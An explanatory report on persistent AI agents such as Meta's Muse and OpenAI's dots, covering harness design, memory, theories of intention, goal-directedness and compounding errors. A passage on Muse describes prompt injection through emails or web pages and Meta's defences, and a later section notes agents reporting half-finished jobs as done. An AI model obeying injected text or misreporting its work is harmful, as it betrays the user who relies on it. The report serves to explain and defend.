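# AI agents that work alongside a person over time: what they need and how reliable they are

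## How a language model becomes an agent that stays with its user

A persistent agent is software that uses a language model to keep working for one person over days or months, even when that person is not talking to it. It may read the person's mail, watch prices, fill in forms on websites and keep a record of what the person likes. Meta released such an agent, Muse, to adults in the United States on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI followed three weeks later with its own, called dots. Unlike these agents, a chatbot stops once it has answered. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) explains that a chatbot helps with the wording of an email, while an agent could in theory receive a colleague's message, work out what the user might want to reply, and send the reply.

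The language model inside such a product only produces text. Other software has to do everything else, from fetching email to clicking buttons on a web page.

### From predicting text to taking action

A language model works on tokens: short words, pieces of longer words, punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this one comes next. A program then picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 such rounds. If c is the text the model starts from, the probability of a whole reply is a product of these single predictions:

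P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so a mistake early in a reply becomes part of the input for the rest. Because the model picks each token partly at random, the same request can produce different replies. The starting text and the reply must together fit in the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once.

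To turn text into action, developers train the model to write tool calls, which are pieces of text in a fixed format that a program can recognise. That program is part of the harness, the software around the model. If a user asks whether Tuesday afternoon is free, the harness puts the question into the context window, along with a description of each available tool. The model writes a call to the calendar tool with Tuesday's date in it. This call is only text until the harness reads it and queries the real calendar. The harness then adds the result to the context window, also as text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model may write another tool call, for example to check travel time, or it may write a plain answer, which ends the loop.

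The agent works in a loop. Let h be everything in the context so far. The model produces an output a, with a probability that depends on h. The harness executes a and obtains an observation o. It then appends a and o to h, and the next round begins with this longer context. A long task repeats the loop many times, so h tends to outgrow the context window. The harness must then drop material or replace older history with a summary, a step engineers call compaction.

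The loop is simple, but a working version needs a good deal of engineering. In explaining why it built a hosted computer for models to use, OpenAI lists some of the problems developers run into: where to put intermediate files, how to keep large tables out of the prompt, how to give network access without creating a security hole, and what to do when a command times out. Any of these can make a task fail, even if the model predicts text well.

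A model on its own keeps no state between calls and has no senses, and these gaps matter more for a persistent agent than for a chatbot. When a conversation seems to continue, the harness has sent the earlier text again, and the model cannot use anything the harness leaves out. Providers often cache intermediate calculations to save time and money, but the cache does not widen what the model can take into account. Similarly, an unread bill in a mailbox has no effect on the model's output until some program fetches the bill and places its text or image in the context.

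The last gap is that a model never starts a call. Something outside has to run it, and for most of the history of these products that was a person typing. When OpenAI released its earlier product ChatGPT agent, team member Isa Fulford said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that the user initiated every task, and that acting unasked was an aim for the future. The usual remedy is a timer. In an example from OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a user asks for an hourly check of Gmail for delivered packages, and ChatGPT sets up a monitoring task. The agent can look attentive because a scheduler runs the model every hour, and each run produces either a reason to contact the user or nothing much.

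A proactive agent, one that acts or offers help without being asked, detects nothing between checks, and its designers set in advance how often it checks. Checking more often uses more computation and gives the model more chances to raise a false alarm.

### Long context, long horizon and long-term memory

Product announcements and research papers alike describe agents as "long-running" or "long-horizon", and the words cover several different things. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, separate three properties:

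| Property | What has it | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | the model | how many tokens it can take into account in a single pass |
| Long horizon | the task | how many decisions or actions, one after another, it requires |
| Long-term memory | the system | whether information from one step or session remains available at a later one |

Any of the three can occur without the others. A model with a short context window can complete a task of several hundred steps if the harness keeps summarising the earlier ones, though a summary may drop a detail the task needs later. A model with a very large context window has no useful long-term memory if each session keeps nothing from earlier ones. A system can remember for years that its user prefers aisle seats without ever carrying out a task longer than three steps.

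The distinction matters in practice because the two problems need different fixes. If an agent forgets in March what its user said in January, a larger context window may do nothing for it, because the January text may never reach the window. The system has to save that text and retrieve it later, and techniques for doing so have been tested in their own experiments. Excellent memory will not rescue a task in which the agent makes a wrong decision at step 12 of 80 and builds on it.

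Chen and colleagues also distinguish two units of time. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from start to success, failure or timeout. A session is one continuous period of interaction between a user and an agent. A session may contain several episodes, and an episode may span several sessions, as when an agent researches something on Monday but needs an answer that its user doesn't give until Thursday. "Long-term" memory in a paper can therefore mean memory that outlasts the task or memory that outlasts the conversation.

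In this report, an agent means a model and its harness together, because that is what a user deals with. Chen and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for the model and its prompting, and treat the harness as separate. Their survey nonetheless supports the wider usage. It reports as a recurring finding that, more often than one might expect, the harness limits how long a task an agent can finish, and that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. How much ability lies in the model and how much in the harness is, according to the survey, one of the field's open measurement problems. Until someone settles that, a success rate describes a particular pairing of model and harness, and it is risky to apply it to another product that runs on the same model.

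### Muse and dots

The two best-documented persistent consumer agents in late 2026 have much the same parts. In both, each user's agent has its own computer in the cloud, connects to the user's accounts, and can work while the user is away. Both also check the model's output before it reaches the outside world.

The main account of Muse is *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, by Sheasha (2026), a Meta engineer. Every user gets an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer on Meta's servers, with a web browser, storage and enough power to compile code. The machine holds the user's files and the credentials for connected services. Connectors link Muse to email, Meta's other apps and even a car or a home, and Muse can write more connectors for services that offer a programming interface. Scheduled jobs start work at set times. For larger tasks, Muse launches sub-agents, which are additional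 runs of the loop that each handle a part. Users reach Muse through its own app, the web or WhatsApp.

Much of the design assumes that someone may already have turned the agent against its user. The usual method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, the harness places that text in the context window, and the model follows it. The model cannot reliably tell a stranger's text from the user's because both arrive in the same form. Meta therefore splits the virtual machine in two. The harness and the tools run in a closed compartment that never contains the real credentials. Outside that compartment, separate models and classifiers inspect the main model's inputs and outputs, and every outside interaction passes through a component called Sentinel, which the agent cannot override.

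This limits damage, and Sheasha claims no more than that. He says Muse "can and will still make mistakes", though Meta expects them to be fewer and less harmful. Meta's staff had used the agent since early 2026, but it did not always work as planned, and some of its mishaps have since become case reports. Meta also pays outsiders to find security flaws, offering up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that succeeds against one user, which suggests that it has not solved the problem.

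OpenAI's dots run on GPT-6 Astra. Keverenge (2026) reported at the launch, in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, that each dot works on a separate cloud machine with a browser and that OpenAI's plugins can link it to over 4,000 apps. Users can talk to the same dot in ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot begins with context from ChatGPT's existing memory, learns how the user likes to work, and keeps working between conversations until the user pauses it.

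How that feels in use depends on small design choices. Voorhees (2026) describes trying a dot for a few days after the launch in *OpenAI's Dots*. At first it could access only its own virtual computer, and it asked for permission to use each additional tool when a task required it. He liked that pacing. He was less happy that each user could have only one dot, with a single long conversation that the search function did not cover, so users had to scroll to find something from earlier in the day. Even a complete transcript may be of little use as memory if the user can't search it.

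The user's rules and the permissions on connected apps both limit what a dot may do. The user sets goals and decides what the dot may do alone. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules for these preferences and a separate check before a dot acts. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that app permissions determine when ChatGPT may read from a connected account and when it may act there, but cannot give it more access than the other service has granted.

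Since 2 December 2026, a dot can also log in to websites with saved passwords. In the United States it can also pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched for some Pro users on 13 November and extended to eligible Plus and Pro users on 2 December. The user approves a login once, and the dot then stays signed in until the website's session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). Wallet payments are stricter. Each time, the user checks the item, total and card and confirms with face or fingerprint, and neither the merchant nor the dot receives the real card number, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI向全球ChatGPT Plus用户推送智能体Dots，支持自动盯降价与授权付款* (2026). However, a website where the dot is already signed in may have the user's card on file, and an order placed there need not go through the Wallet. Protection then depends on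 the dot's rules and the separate check detecting that the click commits the user to a purchase.

OpenAI first restricted dots to its more expensive plans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that the feature takes a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company learn how people use it. The December expansion brought dots to Europe and to the $20-a-month Plus plan, and added a view of background work where users can monitor, stop or redirect tasks. Ortiz, who calls herself one of the biggest sceptics of such agents, set one up on her phone. Without her typing anything further, it began sending her observations that "honestly amazed" her. This is one reporter's experience, but it shows that dots can send messages unprompted.

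Other companies have entered the same market. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* that Anthropic released Claude Duet as a research preview on 21 October. 凤凰网科技 names two other competitors, Instinct and Fo, that were already running when dots appeared.

### A raised internet bill

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists everyday uses, including catching an unexpected increase in the user's internet bill and looking for a better deal. In another, a dot notices that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper and starts a refund request once the user approves. Combining the two gives a small job that uses nearly everything a persistent agent needs. The agent notices the higher bill, finds a cheaper provider and asks before switching. The figures below are invented.

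The agent's work begins with perception. A timer fires at night, the harness fetches new mail, and a bill for $78 enters the context window. To notice that the bill has risen, the agent also needs last month's figure of $60, from stored memory or a search of older mail. The bill might be behind a login that the agent doesn't have, or the model might mistake a one-off $18 repair charge for a price increase. A stranger's email in the same batch might contain a fake bill with instructions for "switching". A missed rise is the hardest of these failures to discover, because the user hears nothing about it and has no reason to suspect one.

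Next the agent has to decide to act. The model writes that it should look for a cheaper plan, and the harness saves this as a task for later runs to take up. If the harness fails to save it, the decision is lost when the call ends. Whether a decision stored this way counts as an intention is partly a philosophical question. The agent may also have misjudged what the user wants. Perhaps the user paid for a faster connection last week because of a new job working from home, and would be irritated by an offer of a slower one.

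The agent then makes a plan: read the current contract, collect offers that are valid at the user's address, compare the costs over a year, and draft a recommendation. Suppose it finds an offer at $55 a month. Staying costs 12 × $78 = $936 a year and switching costs 12 × $55 = $660, a saving of $276. But if the $55 price lasts six months and then rises to $80, the year costs $810 and the saving falls to $126. If the old contract also has a $120 cancellation fee, the user saves only $6 and loses internet service for a morning. An agent that skipped both reading the contract and comparing the actual costs over the year would confidently report a saving of $276.

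The agent then acts, and some actions are more serious than others. Reading offers changes little. Entering the user's address on a comparison site gives away some information. Ordering the new line and cancelling the old one commits the user to a contract, so the agent should stop and ask first. Its request must include the fee and the later price, or the user will not know what they are approving. If the user answers four days later, the agent has to recover what it proposed and check that the offer still stands. Errors can also occur after approval. If a website times out and the harness tries again, the user may end up with two orders. Or the order may succeed and the cancellation fail, yet the agent reports the job as finished. Chen and colleagues list reporting a half-finished job as done among the characteristic failures of long tasks, along with losing track of earlier decisions and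 drifting from the goal.

The approval step protects the user well against an unwanted switch. It protects much less against a bad comparison, because someone who needs the agent is unlikely to have time to check every figure. It doesn't help when the agent misses a bill.

Several kinds of evidence help show how often such a job goes right. Theorists study what it could mean for a model to have an intention, how errors accumulate over many steps, and when an unrequested suggestion is worth the interruption. Experimenters test perception, memory, planning and repetition under controlled conditions, usually one at a time. Field trials and usage records cover agents doing real work, where conditions are less controlled and causes are harder to isolate. Case reports describe single failures in detail but don't show how common they are. Users, courts and insurers decide how much failure they will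 accept and who pays for it.

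## What it would mean for a language model to have an intention

When the agent with the raised internet bill decides to look for a cheaper plan, the harness saves the decision as a line of text, which engineers tend to call a goal or an intention. Whether "intention" is the right word depends on how it is used, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) separates three uses. Someone may intend to change provider next month, compare prices with the intention of saving money, or click a button intentionally. A persistent agent depends most on intentions for the future, because one run of the model usually makes a decision and a different run carries it out. Researchers study what the user wants in separate experiments.

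### What intentions are for

An older philosophical approach treats an intention as a combination of desire and belief. On that view, a woman raises her arm with the intention of hailing a taxi if she wants a taxi, believes that raising her arm will get her one, and raises it for that reason. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Michael Bratman (1984) argued that this leaves out planning. People decide in advance what to do, sometimes between options that look equally good, and the decision then guides their later actions in a way that desire alone does not. Intentions also have to meet a stricter standard of consistency than desires do. A person who knows there is only time today to play basketball or finish a paper can reasonably want to do both, but it would be irrational to intend to do both.

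In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons for settling on plans early. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to do some of it before the moment of action, and people need to coordinate with others and with their own other activities. His example is a flight home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. Intending to take it prompts him to plan how to reach the airport. The afternoon limousine would get him there, but he already plans to meet a friend that afternoon, which rules out the limousine. He can still take a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he weighs speed against cost. If he settles on a cab at six, he will normally take one at six.

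Intentions also resist reconsideration. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and discovers at the door that the tickets cost more than expected. If they were choosing afresh, they might prefer the concert. But reconsidering takes time and may upset other arrangements, so Bratman thinks buying the ticket is reasonable if switching wouldn't bring enough benefit to make up for this. Nobody can weigh this up every time, so people mostly rely on habits, which Bratman judges by their long-run effects. However, someone who learns that the intended act has become impossible must reconsider at once.

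Bratman limits how far this long-run justification applies to people, because he doesn't want to defend someone who follows a rule merely because it is the rule. He conjectures that the limits may be unnecessary for someone designing an AI planner. That seems plausible, since a designer sets the agent's habits for thousands of decisions at once and can reasonably care about how those decisions turn out on average.

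### Software that stored its intentions

Computer scientists soon built on the theory. Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI Architecture* (1991) gave intention equal status with belief and desire in a formal logic, and their *BDI Agents* (1995) described working systems. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) program separately stores what it treats as true of its surroundings, the goals it has to achieve, and the courses of action it has currently chosen.

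The program needs the third store because the world changes while it is working. A program that followed decision theory would recompute its best choice after every change, and the world might change again before it finished. An ordinary program runs its chosen procedure to the end, even if doing so has become pointless. A program that stores its choice can keep it by default and reconsider it only when something important happens.

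In each cycle, a BDI program reads new events, generates options, selects some and adds them to its intentions. It carries out an action if one is due, then deletes any intention it has fulfilled or can no longer fulfil. In practice, each intention is a stack of plans and sub-plans, and the program can suspend a stack until some condition holds.

Designers also choose how firmly the program keeps its commitments. A blindly committed agent refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments. A single-minded agent drops a commitment when its beliefs change, so it would stop trying to buy the $55 internet plan if it learned the offer had expired. An open-minded agent also drops a commitment when its desires change, which is what a user wants after telling it that the old provider is fine.

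Rao and Georgeff's main example was OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial with live radar data at Sydney airport. It ran up to seventy or eighty agents at a time, including one for each arriving aircraft. The agent that set the landing order committed to it single-mindedly. If the wind changed but every aircraft could still meet its assigned time, the agent kept the same order.

### How much of this a to-do file can do

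A persistent agent built on a language model usually has something simpler, such as a plan in its context window or a file of tasks. Writing a decision down matters because the model can otherwise lose it. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model has to make a choice and keep it private in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. The host in Hangman thinks of a word and reveals its letters as the player guesses them. A model can pick a word in its hidden reasoning, but standard chat interfaces discard that reasoning, including the word, after each turn.

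To follow their proof, suppose the visible conversation leaves both "cat" and "car" possible, and the player guesses T. The host must reveal a T if the secret word is "cat" but not if it is "car". A model that receives only the visible conversation has the same input in both cases, so it gives the same probabilities for its answer and cannot be reliably right in both. Baldelli and colleagues also tested this by copying a game partway through and asking about a different possible secret word in each copy. A consistent host says yes to only one. Standard chat models failed whatever their size, as did several systems that retrieve memories. Adding private notes that carried over from turn to turn restored consistency.

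If an agent reports that it has chosen the best of three internet offers and will present it tomorrow, that decision may not last until tomorrow. A written record fixes this if the harness loads it again. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes a store that closely resembles the old BDI designs. Each entry has an objective, an optional condition for acting on it, a note of whether it recurs, and links to the observations behind it. The entry stays pending until resolved, even if nobody mentions it again, and the system protects the linked observations from routine deletion. This is safer than searching old conversations for things that sound like promises, since a search can turn up a job that someone finished months ago.

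Storing a plan doesn't by itself make an agent follow it. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent with four models and eight variations of the instructed plan. The standard plan helped the agent resolve more software issues, but a poor plan was worse than no plan. Periodic reminders of the standard plan reduced violations, which suggests that having the plan in the context window wasn't enough to make the agent follow it.

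*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) scores adherence separately from success, since an agent may follow a bad plan faithfully. Retries and extra steps don't count as violations unless they displace part of the plan. If the agent openly revises its plan, it is scored against the new version, which allows for the reasonable reconsideration that Bratman describes.

The to-do file is weakest at ruling out conflicts. It can hold "cancel the old line on Friday" and "user has a video interview on Friday" indefinitely. BDI programs checked new intentions for compatibility as they added them, but with a to-do file, either the model has to notice the clash or a developer has to write a check for it. Working out how to carry out an intention is easier because a model will readily list steps, though some may depend on abilities the agent doesn't have. *Empty Commitments* (2026) applies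 to this problem an old idea from the philosophy of language, that a promise is defective if the speaker cannot perform the act. For example, an agent can fluently write "I'll check again on Thursday" even if it has no scheduler.

### Three views of what the agent has

Even if the harness and the model together filled every one of Bratman's roles, some philosophers would deny that the agent intended anything. Daniel Dennett's standard is less demanding. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour. That person treats the thing as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. A user who knows that the agent has seen a higher bill and has instructions to save money can predict that it will look for offers. Trying to predict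 this from billions of numerical weights would be hopeless. An obvious objection is that Dennett's standard is too easy to meet, since, as Stephen Stich observes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object qualifies if assuming its rationality yields useful predictions. But the predictions can fail, and they often will if the agent keeps dropping its plans.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a dialogue agent to an improvising actor who has not settled on one character beforehand. At each point the model can continue as any of a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on. This explains why the same request can bring out a cautious agent on one run and a reckless one on the next, which Dennett's approach doesn't address. It also fits the Hangman result, where there was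 no single secret word behind the host's replies. A persistent agent's harness supplies the same instructions and memories every time, which should narrow the range of characters, though it doesn't reduce it to one.

On a stricter view, real intention requires more, such as stable goals, learning from what happens, or a stake in the outcome. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find its behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the outputs are meaningless because literal meaning requires certain kinds of intention that language models cannot plausibly have.

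The best argument for requiring a stake may come from Bratman. He holds that plans have rational force because they help satisfy the planner's own rational desires. If the agent has no desires, its plans serve only the user's desires, and someone could fairly conclude that the intention is also the user's and the agent is just the instrument for carrying it out. The reply is that saving deliberation and coordinating activities are useful whoever benefits, since an assistant who books a flight for someone else still has to remember which flight it was.

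In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers takes a middle position, using the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", and suggests that people talk to a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversation and its memory. This is a helpful way to describe persistent agents, because two users' agents may share the same model while only one has to follow up on a cancelled internet line.

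### Would it still act if the outcome were secure?

A more practical approach is to ask what an agent is acting for. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines this causally. Informally, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would become at least as good for the agent once that outcome was guaranteed under it. For example, Alice waters her plants but wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends their growth.

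More formally, let π be the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and let π′ be an alternative. U is how well things go by the agent's own lights, and Y is the outcome in question. The central condition is:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as π would have made it]

In the internet bill example, again with invented figures, the agent gains 10 points for a lower bill, loses 1 for searching for offers and loses 2 for switching. Searching and switching therefore scores 10 − 1 − 2 = 7, and doing nothing scores 0. Switching can lower the bill only if there is an offer to switch to. As a side effect, the search puts the user's address on a marketing list. Each row below assumes that one outcome is guaranteed and shows whether the agent could then do as well some other way.

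| Outcome guaranteed | Best alternative | Its score | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bill falls | do nothing | 10 | yes |
| A good offer turns up | switch without searching | 10 − 2 = 8 | yes, as a means |
| The address is on the list | do nothing | 0 | no |

The agent foresees that its search will put the user on a marketing list, but that isn't why it searches. The full definition adds conditions for harder cases, such as actions done for several reasons. Alice might give to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, when no single reason would be enough. The definition therefore allows a set of outcomes to count as intended together, provided that no smaller set would be enough to motivate the action.

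Nobody can read the values of U directly from a language model, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test, in which an agent intended an outcome if it acts differently once that outcome is guaranteed. In one trial, GPT-4 was told that a user might be having a heart attack and was asking about chewing aspirin. It urged the user to call emergency services and not to self-treat. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. By this test, it had intended the user to get medical help. When instructed to get a user to say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at the fruit until the user mentioned bananas, then stopped. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting.

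One trial shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. According to the test, GPT-4 had therefore intended to teach the user how. But GPT-4 may not have identified what the text was about until the extra sentence named the explosive, or the sentence may have shifted its priorities from helpfulness to avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive. The behavioural and formal versions are sure to agree only if an agent responds optimally to every such change and alters its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models meet these conditions.

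The test also concerns the intention with which an agent acts. Ward and colleagues deal with commitment by treating the agent as choosing a whole policy, including its future decisions. But a persistent agent's later decisions depend on what the harness gives the model, so a clean result on Monday doesn't guarantee that the agent will have the same aim on Thursday.

### Measuring how strongly an agent pursues a goal

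An agent may pursue a goal strongly or only a little. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes measuring this by how much better we can predict the agent's choices if we assume it pursues the goal than if we assume it chooses at random. An agent that does choose at random scores 0. Suppose the agent picks one of four internet plans and the goal is to pick the cheapest. If it always does so, assuming the goal lets us predict each choice with probability 1 instead of ¼, a gain of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If it picks the cheapest 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, the gain is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.25) + 0.3 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or about 0.64 bits.

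An agent that reliably avoided the cheapest plan would also score above zero, because its choices are predictable too. Making the score negative whenever the agent does worse than chance corrects this. The measure captures how unlikely it is that good performance was accidental, but it doesn't explain poor performance. An agent may choose a bad plan because it can't work out a yearly cost, or because it can but doesn't. Everitt and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), therefore compare what a model achieves on a larger task with what its abilities would allow. Most of the Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI models they tested fell short of full goal-directedness.

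Those models are now old, but the distinction is still useful, because a user whose agent skipped the cancellation fee learns little from hearing that the model passes arithmetic tests. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that irrelevant cues resembling goals affected an agent's behaviour, although the agent coped well when researchers transformed a task without making it harder. This is another hazard, since web pages contain many such cues. Measuring any of this outside a laboratory is difficult. Xu and Rivera (2024) proposed a simpler definition in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* because the most rigorous ones are hard to compute in real settings.

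### Looking for plans inside the model

We can't tell from a model's behaviour alone whether it plans ahead or just produces each word as it comes. In 2025 Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The researchers found that activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit" appeared before the model wrote any of that line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They also inserted the activity for a chosen word in 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the new line ended with that word.

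This is good evidence that the model chose a word in advance and wrote towards it. It doesn't show that models always do this, because the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

Later work has tightened the criteria. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning only if it represents a future word early and that representation influences every word leading up to it. *ParaScopes* (2025) notes a rival "breadcrumbs" explanation, in which information useful for the current word also happens to be useful for later ones. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

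Ma and Rui (2026) are more cautious in *Where's the Plan?*. In all three model families they studied, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the end of the first line, more clearly in larger models. They then replaced that activity to test whether the model depended on it, and only Gemma-3-27B did. The other models kept drawing on the original rhyme word throughout the next line, and replacing the activity had almost no effect on them. A model may therefore not be using information that researchers can read from it. It remains unclear how these results fit with the broader findings, because the studies used different measures.

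Even the clearest of these plans lasts for only one line of verse. It settles a small question and guides the next few words, which is part of what Bratman describes. But it gives a user no reason to expect the agent to remember to cancel a contract next week.

### Which disputes a user can leave alone

Someone who lets an agent handle the internet bill needs the decision to be stored, something to run the model when the plan is due, and a model that follows the stored plan and notices when it conflicts with another. Engineers can test all of this, and users can decide whether to rely on the agent, without settling what an intention is, whether the agent's sentences have literal meaning, or whether Dennett was right. Engineers also have to choose how readily the agent should reconsider a plan. If it reopens the choice of provider whenever a new advertisement arrives, it will keep bothering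 the user. But if it doesn't respond when the user has a change of mind, it may cancel a line they wanted to keep.

Users can also apply the causal test in everyday situations. An agent might be aiming more at completing a switch to a new plan than at lowering the user's bill, and for weeks its behavior would look the same either way. The user can tell it that the current plan is already the cheapest available and see whether it still recommends switching. One answer proves little, because wording alone can change a model's output, but consistent recommendations to switch would suggest that it is aiming more at the switch than at the lower bill.

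The argument about having a stake does matter for trust. A friend who promises to call on Thursday and forgets will usually be embarrassed and may lose some goodwill. The agent faces no such pressure to keep its promise. If it writes that it will check the bill again on Thursday, the user should look for a scheduled job for that date.

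## How errors accumulate over a long task

An agent can store its plan and follow it faithfully and still fail, because a long job gives it many chances to slip. Suppose the job with the internet bill takes n steps and the agent gets each one wrong with probability e. Suppose also that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at the next neither more nor less likely, and that a single wrong step ruins the job. The agent gets the first step right with probability 1 − e, the first two with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e), and all n with probability

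P(success) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step, errors are independent, and any error fails the job, it would complete a 100-step job about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete 90% of such jobs, it would need to cut its error rate to about 0.1% per step.

### LeCun's argument and the reply

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has used this formula to argue against language models in general. In his version each step is a token, and a single wrong token can put an acceptable answer permanently out of reach. If every token carries the same risk, a long enough answer is almost certain to be wrong. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun concluded from this that language models "are doomed". Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun himself called independence between errors a strong assumption, and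 that Fridman asked whether the process might correct itself.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but doubts the assumptions, especially the assumption that errors can't be repaired. If the agent catches and repairs a fraction r of its errors, its error rate per step falls from e to e × (1 − r). When r is 90%, a 1% error rate falls to 0.1%, and the 100-step job succeeds with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

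Agents have good opportunities for repair, because the harness returns the result of every action. A failed login produces an error message, and the agent can notice when a total doesn't match the bill. But the 90% figure assumes that the agent catches errors before they do lasting damage, that its repairs don't introduce new errors, and that every kind of error is equally easy to catch. The last assumption is doubtful. If the model mistook a one-off repair charge for a price rise, it may well make the same mistake when it checks its work. Its own earlier mistakes, still in the context window, may even make further ones more likely.

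Repairing a fixed share of errors only postpones the decline. If each step has a 1% chance of error and 90% of errors are repaired, a job of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of success. The decline remains exponential unless the number of risky steps grows more slowly than the length of the job, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that it does. It argues that a few key tokens determine the direction of a text, while the rest follow from them and are almost never wrong. If a 10,000-token answer had 20 key tokens with a 1% error rate each, and the others carried no risk, it would be right 82% of the time. The argument seems plausible for a single essay or proof, but less so for an agent's errands, where each new provider adds another contract to read and more decisions to get right.

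Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, attribute wrong answers on long, repetitive tasks such as arithmetic to small errors in attention, the part of a model that determines how much each earlier token counts. These errors build up until they cross a threshold. Their formula uses only two numbers, a basic noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens, and it closely matched the accuracy of three models on a variety of tasks, with some deviations.

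### A half-life for agents

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding argument to whole tasks. He measured a task's length by the time a person would need to do it, and proposed that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. In survival analysis, the statistical study of how long things last, this is called a constant hazard.

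To derive the curve, let λ be the hazard per minute and divide a task of t minutes into n small pieces. Each piece fails with probability λt/n, so the agent succeeds with probability (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λt) as the pieces get smaller. The 50% time horizon, T₅₀, is the task length at which this equals one half, so λ = ln 2 / T₅₀. For any other success rate p, solving exp(−λTₚ) = p gives

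Tₚ / T₅₀ = ln p / ln 0.5

For an agent to succeed 80% of the time, tasks must be 0.2231 / 0.6931 = 0.322 times as long as those it completes half the time. As a check, three tasks in a row, each with an 80% chance of success, have a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of all succeeding. For 99%, the ratio is 0.01005 / 0.6931 = 0.0145, or about 1/69. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would therefore reach 80% on tasks of about 19 minutes and 99% on tasks of about 52 seconds.

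The 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord proposed this as a rough pattern in one set of tasks. If the pattern held, he thought, it would suggest that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

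### How METR measures a time horizon

Ord's data came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For the others it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

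P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, not how long the agent can work unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The person in the comparison is also more like a new contractor than an employee who knows the project. For both reasons, the horizon is a poor guide to how many weeks an agent can look after someone's mailbox.

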